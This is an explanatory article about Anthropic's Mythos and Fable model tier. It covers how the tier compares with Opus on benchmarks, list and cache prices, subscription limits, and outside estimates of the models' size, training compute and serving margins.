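As in April, Anthropic chose which results to publish. It ran the robotics test itself, and on one of the cybersecurity tests each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. TechSpot had warned in September that Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 were not independent proof that it beat its competitors. This lack of independence is less of a problem when comparing two Claude models, because Anthropic sells both and has little reason to make Opus look bad. But it does have a reason to pick tests on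 which its newest model has clearly improved.

Anthropic advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work and to use the higher tier's Fable 5.2 for ambitious, open-ended technical problems. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but is well worth using on difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic had already written in June that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. An average over many tests can therefore understate the gap on the work that customers buy the tier to do.

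### Why tiers rank models only within a generation

At any one time, Anthropic can use its best data and training methods in every tier, so the larger model should usually perform better. A few months later it has better methods, and a smaller model trained with them can outperform an older, larger one.

These improvements have recently been larger than the difference between tiers. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 scored 24.7%, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and scored 22 points higher, while its lead over Opus 5.5 was 16 points. Anthropic may have changed the model's size between versions, so some of the improvement may not have come from better methods.

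Release dates are a better guide than version numbers to which models belong to the same generation in this sense. Opus 5.5 has a higher number than Fable 5.2, but it came out seven weeks earlier and scores lower on nearly every test. Opus 5 and Fable 5 share a number, but Opus 5 came out later and beat Fable 5 on several tests. Even between models released in the same month, the higher tier doesn't always score higher. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding buttons and menus on a screen, Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.0% without tools and Opus 4.6 scored 57.7%.

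High test scores for a Mythos-class model are weak evidence of its size, unless the comparison is with an Opus model from around the same time. If a model's rank on a test followed its size, Opus 5.5 would have to be larger than Fable 5.1, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it is.

### Was it a "step change"?

In March, Anthropic's spokesperson called the new model "a step change" without limiting the phrase to any one ability. In the system card twelve days later, Anthropic applied that phrase only to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and described its general results as a "striking leap" on many tests.

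If "step change" means a large improvement on Opus 4.6, the phrase fits the results in coding, mathematics and long texts. It doesn't fit GPQA Diamond, where Mythos Preview gained 3 points, although Opus 4.6's score left little room for improvement. The phrase can also mean a lasting break from the earlier trend, and the evidence for that is weaker. The index bent upward, but the error bars were large and the next Opus returned to the earlier trend. By July, Anthropic was selling an Opus that came close to the new tier in most areas.

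The phrase fits cybersecurity best, and there is outside evidence for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. It estimated that this advance was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

Opus took longer to catch up in cybersecurity. Opus 5 found flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but was far behind at exploiting them. Size may not be the main reason, because Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. In September, Opus 5.5 overtook the higher tier in this area too. With its safeguards off, it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 regained the lead in November with 76.3%.

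## What the tier costs its users

Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25/$125 in April 2026, and by November it was selling the tier's newest models at $8/$40. The tier has always cost more than the Opus model on sale at the time, as the leaked draft had indicated. But a model that needs fewer tokens for a task can cost less to use than one with a lower list price, and most subscribers don't pay by the token.

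### List prices and a sample job

| Model | Date of the price | List price | Cost of the sample job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | $15/$75 | $45 |
| Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | $25/$125 | $75 |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | $10/$50 | $30 |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | $10/$50 | $30 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | $8/$40 | $24 |
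| Opus 5 | August 31, 2026 | $5/$25 | $15 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | $4/$20 | $12 |
| Sonnet 5 | August 31, 2026 | $2/$10 | $6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | August 31, 2026 | $1/$5 | $3 |

The prices dated August 31 are from Anthropic's rate card, which took effect that day. The others are from its announcements, product pages and an earlier price list.

The sample job has 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. A company might use that many to summarize 200 contracts of 10,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens per summary. On Mythos 5 the input costs $20 (2 × $10) and the output costs $10 (0.2 × $50), for a total of $30. Because an output token costs five times as much as an input token on every model, the job always costs the same as 3 million input tokens. A job with more output and less input would have a different price on each model, but Mythos Preview would still cost five times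 as much as Opus 5.

These totals assume that every model splits the contracts into the same number of tokens, but token counts can differ between models, as they do between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, in which the customer waits for the results, so the contracts would cost $15 on Fable 5. It charges 10% more to keep the processing in the United States. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, $16/$80.

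Mythos and Fable have the same list price in each generation, so vetted organizations pay nothing extra per token to use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

### The price compared with Opus

In April, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. In June, Fable 5 cost only twice as much as Opus 4.8. The ratio rose to two and a half in September, when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at 20% below the price of Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. It returned to two in November, when Anthropic cut the higher tier's price by 20% as well.

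The new tier soon cost less than Opus once had. An older Anthropic price list confirms that Opus 4.1 cost $15/$75, a price that lasted until *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced the cut in November 2025. Less than seven months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at a third less than the old Opus price.

Mythos Preview is therefore the only model in the new tier that has cost more than every Opus model. The draft says the tier was more expensive than Opus, which is true of the later models only if "Opus" means the Opus model on sale at the same time.

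The price list doesn't show whether running costs or margins fell, as was also true of the earlier cut to Opus, but competition probably played a part. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, points out that the new $8/$40 price is 20% below the standard rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 had matched that rate at $10/$50.

### Text the model has already processed

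Many customers use these models as agents, which work through a task in steps such as reading files, running programs and checking the results. The model retains no information between requests, so the software has to resend the whole conversation at every step. Most of that text is the same as before. With caching, Anthropic stores the results of processing the text and reuses them.

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes (a cache write) and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Reusing stored text (a cache read) has usually cost a tenth of the input price, which is $1.50 per million tokens on Opus 4.1, $0.50 on Opus 5 and $1.00 on Fable 5. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the cache read price to $0.25, a fortieth of the input price.

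Cache reads add up quickly because the conversation keeps growing. Suppose an agent takes 81 steps and each step adds about 6,200 tokens. It sends only 500,000 new tokens in total, but it also sends the earlier ones again at every step, which adds up to about 20 million cached tokens. If it writes 200,000 tokens along the way, the job costs:

| Model | Cache reads, per million tokens | 20 million cached tokens | 500,000 new tokens | 200,000 output tokens | Total |
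|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $1.00 | $20 | $5 | $10 | $35 |
| Fable 5.1 | $0.25 | $5 | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $4 | $4 | $8 | $16 |
| Opus 5 | $0.50 | $10 | $2.50 | $5 | $17.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $4 | $2 | $4 | $10 |

The table leaves out the extra charge for cache writes. That charge would add $1.25 to the Fable 5 bill at the five-minute rate. Without caching, the same job on Fable 5 would cost $215.

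Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's $10/$50 list price but cut the cost of this job by 43%. The job costs twice as much on Fable 5 as on Opus 5, but only 14% more on Fable 5.1, because cache reads on Fable 5.1 are half the price of those on Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic cut the cache price for Opus as well. Cache reads now cost the same on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and the job costs 60% more on Fable.

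In real use, cache reads can account for even more of the cost. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) calculated the list price of ten days of work in Claude Code, and cache reads made up 67% of the cost on Fable 5. At that share, a 75% cut in the price of cache reads would halve the bill if Fable 5.1 used the same number of tokens. Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.1 costs up to 45% less than Fable 5.

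### Why a cheaper token can mean a more expensive task

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both models on the tests in its Intelligence Index at their highest effort setting, which controls how much work a model puts into a problem. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5 at $3.14. Cheaper cache reads saved about $1.40 per task, but Fable 5.1 also wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens, which outweighed the saving.

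Customers could still get a better result for less money by choosing a lower setting. One step below the maximum, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and scored 65 on the index, compared with 62 for Fable 5 at its maximum. Across its five settings, Fable 5.1's output varied 11-fold in tokens, while its score ranged only from 58 to 66. The setting can therefore affect the bill more than the choice between Fable and Opus.

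Differences in token use can also shrink the gap between tiers. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put the cost per task at $2.75 for Fable 5 and $2.03 for Opus 5, with nearly equal scores. Fable's tokens cost twice as much, but its tasks cost only 35% more, which suggests that it used roughly a third fewer tokens. (These costs aren't directly comparable with the September ones. Both models had higher scores and higher costs in September, although their list prices had not changed.)

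Mythos Preview had shown the same effect in April on BrowseComp, where it used about a fifth as many tokens as Opus 4.6. At five times the price per token, its searches would have cost about as much as Opus 4.6's, assuming a similar mix of input and output tokens.

A lower-tier model can cost more per task than a higher-tier one. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 in June at a promotional price, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that at full price it would cost more per task than Opus 4.8. At its highest effort setting, Sonnet 5 generated about 40% more tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6.

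A new version can also offset part of a price cut by using more tokens. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two thirds with Opus 4.5, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) found that the model needed 60% more tokens than Opus 4.1 to complete the firm's tests. If the bill rose in proportion to the tokens, customers saved a little under half. Opus 4.5 used fewer tokens than Sonnet 4.5, the model in the tier below, in a comparison reported by Anthropic. At medium effort, it matched Sonnet's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Output tokens cost $25 per million for Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so the output bill would have been 60% lower with Opus.

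### Paying for failed attempts

The costs per task above cover attempts, whether or not they succeed. If a customer can recognize a failure and try again, and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt / success rate

A $3 attempt that works half the time costs $6 per finished task, while a $4 attempt that works 80% of the time costs $5. The gap is often larger, because finding the failures also takes someone's time.

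A higher success rate can justify the higher tier's price on some tasks but not others. In Anthropic's November results, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, while Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. Fable costs twice as much per token, but if both models used the same number of tokens per project, it would cost only about 3% more per finished project. On the same assumption, it would cost almost twice as much per finished task on the computer-use test OSWorld, where it led by only about 2 points.

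The formula underestimates the weaker model's cost on hard problems. A model that fails because a bug is beyond its ability will probably fail again on the second attempt, and the customer pays for both attempts. The more expensive model may be the only one that can solve such problems.

The clearest case of the higher tier being cheaper is FrontierCode 2.0, a test in which a model writes changes to open-source software that must be good enough for the project to accept. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at the "high" setting. Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at its maximum setting for almost the same score, even though its tokens are half the price of Fable's. At its own maximum setting, however, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

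This comparison uses the most expensive setting for Opus but not for Fable. Opus 5.5 might have scored nearly as well at a lower setting for much less than $12.82, so the result doesn't show that Fable is generally cheaper for coding. With an earlier pair of models, Anthropic found that Opus 5 nearly matched Fable 5 on CursorBench at half the cost per task.

Customers can combine tiers in one job. Anthropic lets a cheaper model do the work and consult Fable as an "advisor" when it gets stuck, so the customer pays the higher price for only part of the work.

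### Credits for the first users

Only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits, so members did not have to pay the full $25/$125 price themselves.

The $100 million is the value of the credits at list price, and providing them may have cost Anthropic a quite different amount. At list price, the credits would pay for about 1.3 million jobs like the contract summaries above. An equal split among the more than 50 organizations in the program at launch would give each a little under $2 million in credits.

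Because of the credits and the restricted access, ordinary customers never had the chance to accept or refuse the $25/$125 price, so it is weak evidence of what the market would have paid for the model.

### Subscription limits

Fable 5 was open to ordinary customers in June, but the terms depended on how they paid. Customers who paid by the token could use it fully from the first day. For subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee, Anthropic planned a staged release because it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It included Fable 5 in the paid plans through June 22. From June 23, subscribers would have to buy usage credits, which cover use beyond what a plan includes. Anthropic aimed to restore the model as a standard part of the plans once it had enough capacity.

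The June 12 suspension interrupted this schedule after three days. After access returned, Anthropic extended the free period to July 19 and let subscribers use up to half their weekly usage limit on Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers*. Fable 5 used up the limit faster than other Claude models.

From July 20, subscribers on the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could still use Fable 5 for up to half of their usage limits. Anthropic removed it from the $20 Pro plan and gave those subscribers a one-time $100 credit. At list prices, and not counting cache writes, that credit would cover almost three runs of the 81-step job above on Fable 5.

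The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic acknowledged demand had been hard to manage and said it was adding capacity. According to the article, Anthropic kept Fable in the more expensive plans mainly because of competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which offered similar performance at a third of the cost. Willison (2026) asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model, and wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training to free up chips for serving that model.

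Anthropic was therefore short of capacity just after it had priced Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. It limited how much subscribers could use the model instead of charging enough to reduce demand to what it could serve, so the list price alone understates how scarce the model was.

The July rules still apply to all three Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Max subscribers, those on the newer Ultra plan, and companies with premium seats can use up to half of their weekly limits on Fable, but they get no extra usage. Pro subscribers and people with standard seats pay for Fable with usage credits, and people on the free plan can't use it. Anthropic also offered extra Fable usage for a limited time after it launched version 5.2.

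A price cut for customers who pay by the token doesn't necessarily help subscribers. Fable 5.1's cheaper cache reads lowered the charge per token but did not raise the subscription limits, and the model wrote more. Two days after its release, according to paddo, Reddit users were complaining that Max subscribers could use up a five-hour allowance "in as little as 15-20 minutes".

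## The computing power needed to train and run a larger model

Anthropic rationed Fable 5 in July because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. A larger model needs more computing power, but how much more depends on whether its active parameters have grown or only its total parameters. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

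Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who posts estimates about AI hardware online, guesses that Mythos 5 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion in total. He may be wrong, but a model of that size illustrates where the costs come from.

### Reading the input

The model first processes the whole request. Each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so this step takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. With 1.3 trillion active parameters, that is about 2.6 trillion FLOP for one token and 2.6e18 FLOP for a million tokens.

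The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens at once and sit idle less. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do up to 5e15 FLOP a second with 8-bit numbers. Nesov assumes it reaches 60% of that in practice, so a million input tokens would take one chip about 870 seconds. At $3.30 an hour, his estimate of the long-term rental price, this costs about $0.79. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.

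The total number of parameters doesn't affect this calculation. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need the same number of FLOP to process a page as one with 10 trillion, if both had 1.3 trillion active parameters.

The 2-FLOP rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which can grow with the square of the text's length. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes tests in which the wait before the first word grew that way for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. So the rule is probably a decent approximation for Claude models, even on long texts.

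### Writing the output

A model writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, explains that for each token, the chips must read the model's parameters (weights) and the stored results for the conversation so far from memory. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model can write. PitchBook links this limit to Anthropic's pricing for Opus, which charges five times as much for output as for input.

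Chips calculate much faster than they read from memory. A GB300 chip could do 625 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. If each parameter takes up one byte and the model is writing a single token for a single customer, the chip does only 2 FLOP per byte, so it would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many requests together. The chips read the weights once and use them for every request in the group, but they still read each stored conversation separately.

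Nesov's example uses a rack of 72 GB300 chips with about 20 terabytes (TB) of memory. The model's weights fill half of it, and conversations fill the rest. He estimates that each token of a conversation takes 230 kilobytes, so a conversation of 500,000 tokens takes 115 gigabytes (GB), and about 87 of them fit. The rack reads the weights once per step for all 87 conversations, so each conversation's share is 10 TB divided by 87, which is also about 115 GB. Adding the conversation's own data brings the total to 230 GB per step. If the rack served only one conversation, it would read over 10,000 GB per step, about 44 times as much.

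Nesov also assumes that the model gains an average of three tokens per step by guessing a few tokens ahead and keeping the correct guesses. On those assumptions, a million output tokens take 3.8 hours of one chip's time and cost about $12.50. That is 16 times the cost of reading a million tokens, although Anthropic charges only five times as much for output as for input.

The $12.50 figure depends heavily on conversation length. Half a million tokens is very long, and with shorter conversations more requests fit on the rack, which lowers the cost of reading per request. The figure also depends on having enough customers to fill the rack, so the same model can cost much more to run at a quiet hour than at a busy one.

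### Fitting the model into memory

All of the model's experts have to be in memory, and 87 requests served together use so many different experts that the chips read most of them at every step. At one byte per parameter, 10 trillion parameters take up 10 TB. A GB300 chip has less than 0.3 TB of memory, so a company has to spread the model over many chips with very fast links between them.

| System | Chips | Linked memory | Share that 10 TB of weights would fill |
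|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 1,560% |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 64 | About 6 TB | 167% |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 14 TB | 71% |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | 20 TB | 50% |

Nesov's rule of thumb is that the weights should fill no more than half of the memory, and a 10-trillion-parameter model on a GB300 rack just meets it. The model would also fit on a GB200 rack, but the remaining 4 TB would hold only about 35 of the long conversations instead of 87. With fewer requests sharing each read of the weights, the data read from memory per request would rise by about 75%.

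The model doesn't fit in one Trainium 2 Ultra system, the type Anthropic gets from Amazon. Anthropic could divide the model's layers among several systems, but every token would then have to go through all of them in turn. Reading the full memory of a Trainium 2 Ultra takes about 33 milliseconds, so each extra system adds a noticeable delay. Nesov thinks a company would run its best model on at most one such system, one GB300 rack, or two of the faster-reading GB200 racks, because using more would make the model too slow.

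Google's newest AI chips, called TPUs, offer far more memory. Google can link 9,216 of them, each with 192 GB, for a total of nearly 1,800 TB. The links are less direct than in Nvidia's racks, so the practical limit for a fast model is much lower than that total, but 10 TB should not be a problem.

### Newer hardware can cut the cost of the same model

Once a model fits comfortably on a system, adding total parameters has little effect on the cost per token. A model that barely fits on today's systems can therefore become much cheaper to run when larger systems arrive. In an April discussion of the price of Mythos Preview, one commenter estimated that running a model of 10 trillion parameters or more might cost twice as much on the smaller rack-sized systems as on the largest.

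Newer chips also do more calculation per dollar. Nesov estimates that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will do 3.5 times as many FLOP per second as the current one for about 1.9 times the cost, so a dollar would buy about 1.8 times as many FLOP. Epoch AI has measured a similar effect across the industry. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work.

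This makes price cuts hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 and generated text faster, which one of Nesov's readers took as a sign that it was much smaller. Nesov thinks the size may not have changed. Amazon was still building the Trainium 2 Ultra systems during 2025, so in his view the earlier Opus models had to run on hardware that was too small for them. Neither has inside evidence. Either explanation could also apply to the price cut from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

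### How much computing power training takes

Training also involves reading text, but the model has to learn from it. After each batch, the computer works backward through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much calculation as reading did. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group fills gaps in its database of AI models. It uses the same formula and, for mixture-of-experts models, counts only the active experts.

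In April 2026, Nesov applied it to Mythos. He assumed a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 144 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × 1.2 trillion × 144 trillion, or about 1e27 FLOP (a 1 followed by 27 zeros).

He then compared this with the chips Anthropic might have had. He assumed the company used 300 megawatts' worth, which could mean about 300,000 Trainium 2 chips or 200,000 Nvidia H100s. Either set can do about 4e20 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Running at 40% of that speed for three months, they would complete about 1.3e27 FLOP.

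The agreement between the two results doesn't confirm the size of Mythos, because Nesov chose the size to suit the computing power. He was asking how big a model Anthropic could sensibly have trained. In later posts he used the full 1.3e27 FLOP, which raised his figure from 1.2 trillion active parameters to 1.3 trillion.

At his estimated rental price of $9.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of Trainium 2 chips, the three months would cost about $710 million. Epoch AI, citing reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion, so the company could afford a run of this size. But the $710 million covers only the first and main phase of training. In the later phase, the model generates many tokens as it practices tasks, so the memory limits on serving apply there too.

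### How firm the 1e27 figure is

Nesov estimated the 300 megawatts from the 1 to 2 gigawatts that he thinks each leading AI company had in late 2025. Anthropic has not said how much power it used for Mythos. The three months is also an assumption. The 40% is better supported, because Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the usual range for large training runs.

Errors in these numbers have a limited effect on the estimated size. With more computing power, a company would normally increase both the model's size and the amount of training text, so the best number of active parameters grows only with the square root of computing power. Using half as much power, or training for half as long, would lower Nesov's figure from 1.3 trillion to about 0.95 trillion. So would using 16-bit numbers, which H100 chips process half as fast.

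The figure of 120 tokens per parameter is less certain. Nesov started from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which suggests that about 40 tokens per parameter is best for a dense model trained with 4e25 FLOP. He tripled this because a 2025 research paper found that a mixture of experts needs about three times as many when one eighth of its parameters are active. He also applied the Llama 3 result to a training run more than 30 times larger. One reader objected that the best ratio probably keeps rising as training runs grow, in which case Mythos would have fewer active parameters and more training text.

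Nesov's method also assumes that Anthropic wanted the best model it could get from its training budget. A company with many customers might prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because each token would cost less to serve. Nesov allowed for this in his April comment and suggested that the real number might be closer to 800 billion active parameters. With the same 1e27 FLOP, training that model would have taken about 208 trillion tokens.

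Epoch AI calls an estimate "speculative" when it rests mostly on plausible ranges for unreported facts such as the hardware and the training time. It considers these estimates, including its own for OpenAI's GPT-4, accurate only to within a factor of about 31 in either direction. By that standard, Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27 means the true figure could be anywhere from 4e25 to 4e28. The top of that range is implausible because it would have taken more than 9 gigawatts for three months, but the bottom is harder to rule out from the hardware alone.

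### From active parameters to 10 trillion in total

The training formula doesn't give the total number of parameters. Nesov got from 1.3 trillion active parameters to 10 trillion total by assuming that about one in eight is active. In April he gave a looser estimate, that 1.2 trillion active parameters would probably suit a model with at least 5 to 10 trillion in total.

Nesov also guessed from the hardware that Opus 4 had about 3 trillion parameters, because at one byte each they would fill half the memory of a Trainium 2 Ultra system. Anthropic was due to get large numbers of Google's newest TPUs in 2026, so he thought it could move up from Opus to a model with about 10 trillion. Elon Musk had recently said that his company xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, and Nesov took this as a sign of what the industry was ready to attempt.

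Anthropic had the hardware to serve a 10-trillion-parameter model, but that doesn't prove it built one, because the TPUs could also run smaller models and have room for models several times larger.

A reader challenged the one-in-eight ratio of active to total parameters, arguing that open models, whose sizes are public, had become much sparser. Most had about one parameter in 20 active, and Kimi K2 had one in 30. The newer models A.X K2 and Kimi K3 fit that pattern, at about one in 21 and one in 27. If Mythos had Kimi K3's ratio, 1.3 trillion active parameters would mean about 35 trillion in total, and a total of 10 trillion would mean only about 370 billion active.

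Nesov replied that the Chinese developers of these models lacked the computing power to train and run many active parameters, so they added experts to compensate. He argued that for a given total number of parameters, a denser model is better but costs more, and that Anthropic could afford it. The summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* gives some support for this. According to the summary, Patel, who founded the chip research firm, contrasts OpenAI's sparser models with Anthropic's denser ones. But the summary gives no ratio, and a model can be denser than OpenAI's without having one parameter in eight active.

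The same reader questioned the assumption of one byte per parameter. Many companies store weights as 4-bit numbers, which take half a byte, and SemiAnalysis had reported in February that most leading developers had stopped running their models in the 8-bit format. At 4 bits, 10 trillion parameters need 5 TB. They would fit in one Trainium 2 Ultra system, with little memory left for conversations, and would use about a third of a GB200 rack's memory. Nesov accepted that 4-bit weights might be common in smaller models but expected companies to pay for the hardware to run their largest ones at higher precision.

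If the reader is right about precision, a model with 10 trillion parameters becomes easier to serve, but so does one with 20 trillion, and a rack's memory becomes even less useful for estimating the size of the model running on it. Nesov's estimate of the total parameters is therefore much less well supported than his estimate of the active parameters, which at least follows from a formula.

### Serving cost and the 80% margin

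Anthropic doesn't publish what it spends to serve each model. The figure outsiders cite most often is an 80% gross margin for Opus 4.8, which they attribute to Patel. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of serving. If the margin were the same for input and output, a million input tokens, for which Anthropic charged $5, would cost about $1 to serve.

SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's margin on serving at over 70% in April, the margin on Opus 4.8 at over 80% in June, and the margin on all per-token sales at over 85% in July. Nesov suspects that SemiAnalysis partly inferred these figures from the number of chips Anthropic could have been using. Anthropic has not confirmed any of them.

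Nesov's calculation for Mythos 5 gives a similar result. It depends on what customers actually send, and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, nearly 99% of Fable 5's tokens on a typical day were input. Most input is text the model has already processed, which Anthropic sells at a discount. Nesov used slightly more cautious numbers. Out of a million tokens, suppose that 882,000 are cached, 98,000 are new input and 20,000 are output:

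| Type of token | Number | Anthropic's charge | Nesov's estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 882,000 | $0.88 | Close to zero |
| New input | 98,000 | $0.98 | $0.08 |
| Output | 20,000 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $2.86 | $0.33 |

This is a margin of 89%. At the November prices for Fable 5.2, including the cheaper cache reads, the same customer would pay $1.76, and Anthropic would still keep 81% of that if its serving cost stayed the same. It could therefore have afforded all of its price cuts since June without making the model smaller.

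A high margin is poor evidence of the model's size. If Mythos 5 had twice as many active parameters and the same total, Nesov's method would still give a margin of about 82%, which also fits what SemiAnalysis reported.

The rental price of the chips matters more. Nesov calculated that SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic, charges 2.6 to 4 times the normal long-term rate. At three times that rate, the margin in the table would fall to about 66%.

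### Why the company's overall margin is lower

Figures for Anthropic's overall gross margin are well below 80%. The Information reported 40% for 2025, from which Epoch AI calculated that serving customers cost $2.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's October prospectus for selling shares to the public suggests that PitchBook's estimate was too low. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $11.6 billion in revenue that quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Even if all the computing spending had gone to serving customers, 52% of revenue would have been left. The gross margin could be as low as 44% only if Anthropic had large serving costs other than computing.

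Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing cost fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra cautions that the ratio isn't a gross margin, because the computing cost includes more than serving customers.

An 80% margin on Opus 4.8 is compatible with these company-wide numbers because it applies only to customers who pay list price by the token. Anthropic also serves subscribers, who pay a fixed fee however much of their allowance they use, and free users.

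### Was $25/$125 a real price?

The price of Mythos Preview started an argument online in April. One commenter said it was not a real price, because Project Glasswing was in effect charity and Anthropic charged its partners only so that they would not waste a scarce model. The commenter also doubted that a "real" price had a clear meaning when there were so few chips and so much demand.

Another commenter thought five times the price of Opus was probably realistic, though perhaps a little high. They expected that price to be much too high by late 2026, when Anthropic would have better systems to run the model on and OpenAI would have a competing model.

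The second commenter correctly predicted that the price would fall, and it fell sooner than they expected. In June, Anthropic charged $10/$50 for a model it described as comparable or somewhat stronger. This doesn't prove the first commenter wrong, because Anthropic may never have set the April price with ordinary customers in mind.

Neither view gives the cost of serving Mythos Preview. A price five times that of Opus doesn't mean the model needed five times as much computing. Nesov estimates that Mythos 5 has only twice as many active parameters as Opus 4.8, because he thinks Anthropic trained it with four times as much compute and the best size grows with the square root of compute. The June price was twice that of Opus 4.8 as well, but prices also depend on competition and on how many chips are free, so the match may be a coincidence.

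### Anthropic's supply of computing power

Anthropic made two large deals for computing power in the month it released Mythos Preview. On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of new TPUs, starting in 2027. In a filing with the US financial regulator, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts, on the condition that Anthropic continues to do well commercially.

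On April 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon for training and running Claude, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Amazon said Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion over ten years. Anthropic also said it was already using more than a million Trainium 2 chips. Nesov's hypothetical training run would have needed fewer than a third of them, although Anthropic probably had fewer chips when it trained Mythos.

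In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that its growth had put "an inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. Free users and subscribers had noticed worse reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion. The announcement came seven weeks before the company opened the Mythos-class tier to the public, so the computing shortage that led to the limits on Fable 5 predated Fable 5.

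From May to October, Anthropic made a series of deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports these deals from the prospectus, where Anthropic wrote that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Anthropic runs them on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that assigns work to the different chips. This makes it harder for outsiders to infer a model's size from any one kind of hardware.

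Forlini also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The company expects the plan to make it less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power but also compete with it.

Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2026. Patel has made a forecast of that size, but his included the computing power that cloud companies use to sell Claude to their own customers. He expected Anthropic to have a little over 2 gigawatts of its own.

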